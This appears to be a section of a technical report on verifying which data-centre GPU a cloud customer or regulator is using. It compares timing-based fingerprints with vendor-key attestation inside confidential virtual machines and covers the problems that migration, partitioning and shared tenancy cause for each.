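In a cloud, a changed fingerprint, which is usually taken as a sign of cheating, may just mean that a customer switched off a virtual machine overnight and the provider started it on another server in the morning. If the provider has 1,000 GPUs of the same model and assigns them at random, the customer has a 0.1% chance of getting the same one again.

Alpay and Alpay treat moving a job to another accelerator after enrolment as an attack that their certificate should detect. That makes sense if the customer's contract is for one particular machine. Most customers probably care only that the new GPU is the right model and in the right country, and they can't determine that from a mismatch with an earlier latency map.

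The GPU can also change during a session. NVIDIA lists live migration as a feature of its vGPU software, which lets a running virtual machine move to other hardware without a restart. A fingerprint taken earlier in the session may therefore describe a GPU that the customer no longer uses.

Customers often can't find out which chip they are supposed to have. In an example from NVIDIA, a virtual machine with a virtual H100 queries the driver for details of its GPU. The driver returns "N/A" for the serial numbers of the GPU and the chassis. It does return a UUID, but this presumably belongs to the virtual GPU. The provider would have to tell the customer which physical chip they have, and the fingerprint could then test this claim.

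Without such a claim, the verifier has to search the provider's whole fleet for a match, and with enough chips on record, even an outside chip is likely to match one of them by chance. The verifier also can't tell which seeds to use, because each enrolled chip should have its own secret list. It could use the same seeds for every chip, but then an operator who sees a seed on one chip could record the other chips' answers to it before the verifier tests them.

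A regulator has an easier task than a customer because it can deal directly with the provider, which knows which chip is in which server and can run the fingerprint program outside any virtual machine. The provider still has to wait for the customers on that server to finish, or interrupt them.

### What the fingerprint studies tested

Neither of the two main proposals for fingerprinting data-centre GPUs includes a test on a partitioned or time-sliced chip. Tee and Happel rented H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran their race on all the SMs, and their high accuracy applies to that arrangement. Alpay and Alpay also had whole GPUs, since their maps include the full number of SMs on each product. They excluded interference between customers from their work. Their own program supplied a steady load in their six-hour test, unlike the load from an unknown neighbour.

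Monfared and colleagues tested their puzzles in virtual machines on Google's cloud, but do not say whether other customers were using the same GPUs. They also ran the memory test under what they call "remote execution" and report that data in HBM remained clearly distinguishable from data elsewhere. They do not say how far away the remote machine was.

In the laboratory, DrawnApart tested desktops and phones that were otherwise idle. A simple first test for shared hosting would be to enrol a few dozen H100s as whole chips, divide them into MIG instances, and check whether any instance still matches its chip. Researchers could then repeat the test under time-slicing and MPS, with other tenants' jobs starting and stopping at random.

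### Vendor-key attestation inside a virtual machine

Vendor-key attestation avoids most of these problems because the GPU's load doesn't affect whether a signature is valid. Gu and colleagues tested it in a cloud-like setting, using a server with eight H100s. They passed one through to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host from reading it.

Their threat model allows the host to detach the GPU and reassign it to another virtual machine. A replacement GPU would lack the session keys, so the original virtual machine would have to start again. The replacement's certificate would also contain a different device identity. Before anyone else can access the old GPU's memory, one of that GPU's security processors deletes the keys and wipes the data.

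Checking certificates is also more convenient for a customer who gets a different chip every day. The new chip's certificate leads back to NVIDIA, like the old one's, so the customer can confirm that the chip is a genuine H100 without having enrolled it. If the contract promises a particular chip, the customer can compare its device identity with the one recorded earlier. This doesn't require searching a fleet, and a genuine chip won't fail the check because a neighbouring chip is busy.

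A verifier outside the cloud receives the GPU's report through the virtual machine, so it must also rely on the processor's own attestation to check first that the virtual machine is running the right software. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively compromises the GPU's protection as well, and they list several published flaws in the Intel and AMD systems. Monfared and colleagues cite TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that breaks such systems by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud provider has.

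Attestation and timing could work together. Gu and colleagues explain that in confidential computing mode, a GPU's computing units fault if they try to read ordinary host memory after they have started using protected memory. An operator who had moved the 60 GB block to the host would therefore have to copy it back and decrypt it before the GPU could compute the hash, which should take longer than reading it directly over PCIe. This delay would make the memory test more sensitive, and the attestation signature would show which chip had answered.

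Many cloud customers can't use attestation. Gu and colleagues describe one whole GPU passed through to one virtual machine as the typical arrangement, and their server didn't support the protected mode with several GPUs at once. Customers who rent a time-sliced share of a T4 can't use attestation because the chip lacks the necessary hardware. They could use timing challenges instead, but these are least reliable on shared GPUs, where other customers' work affects every result.
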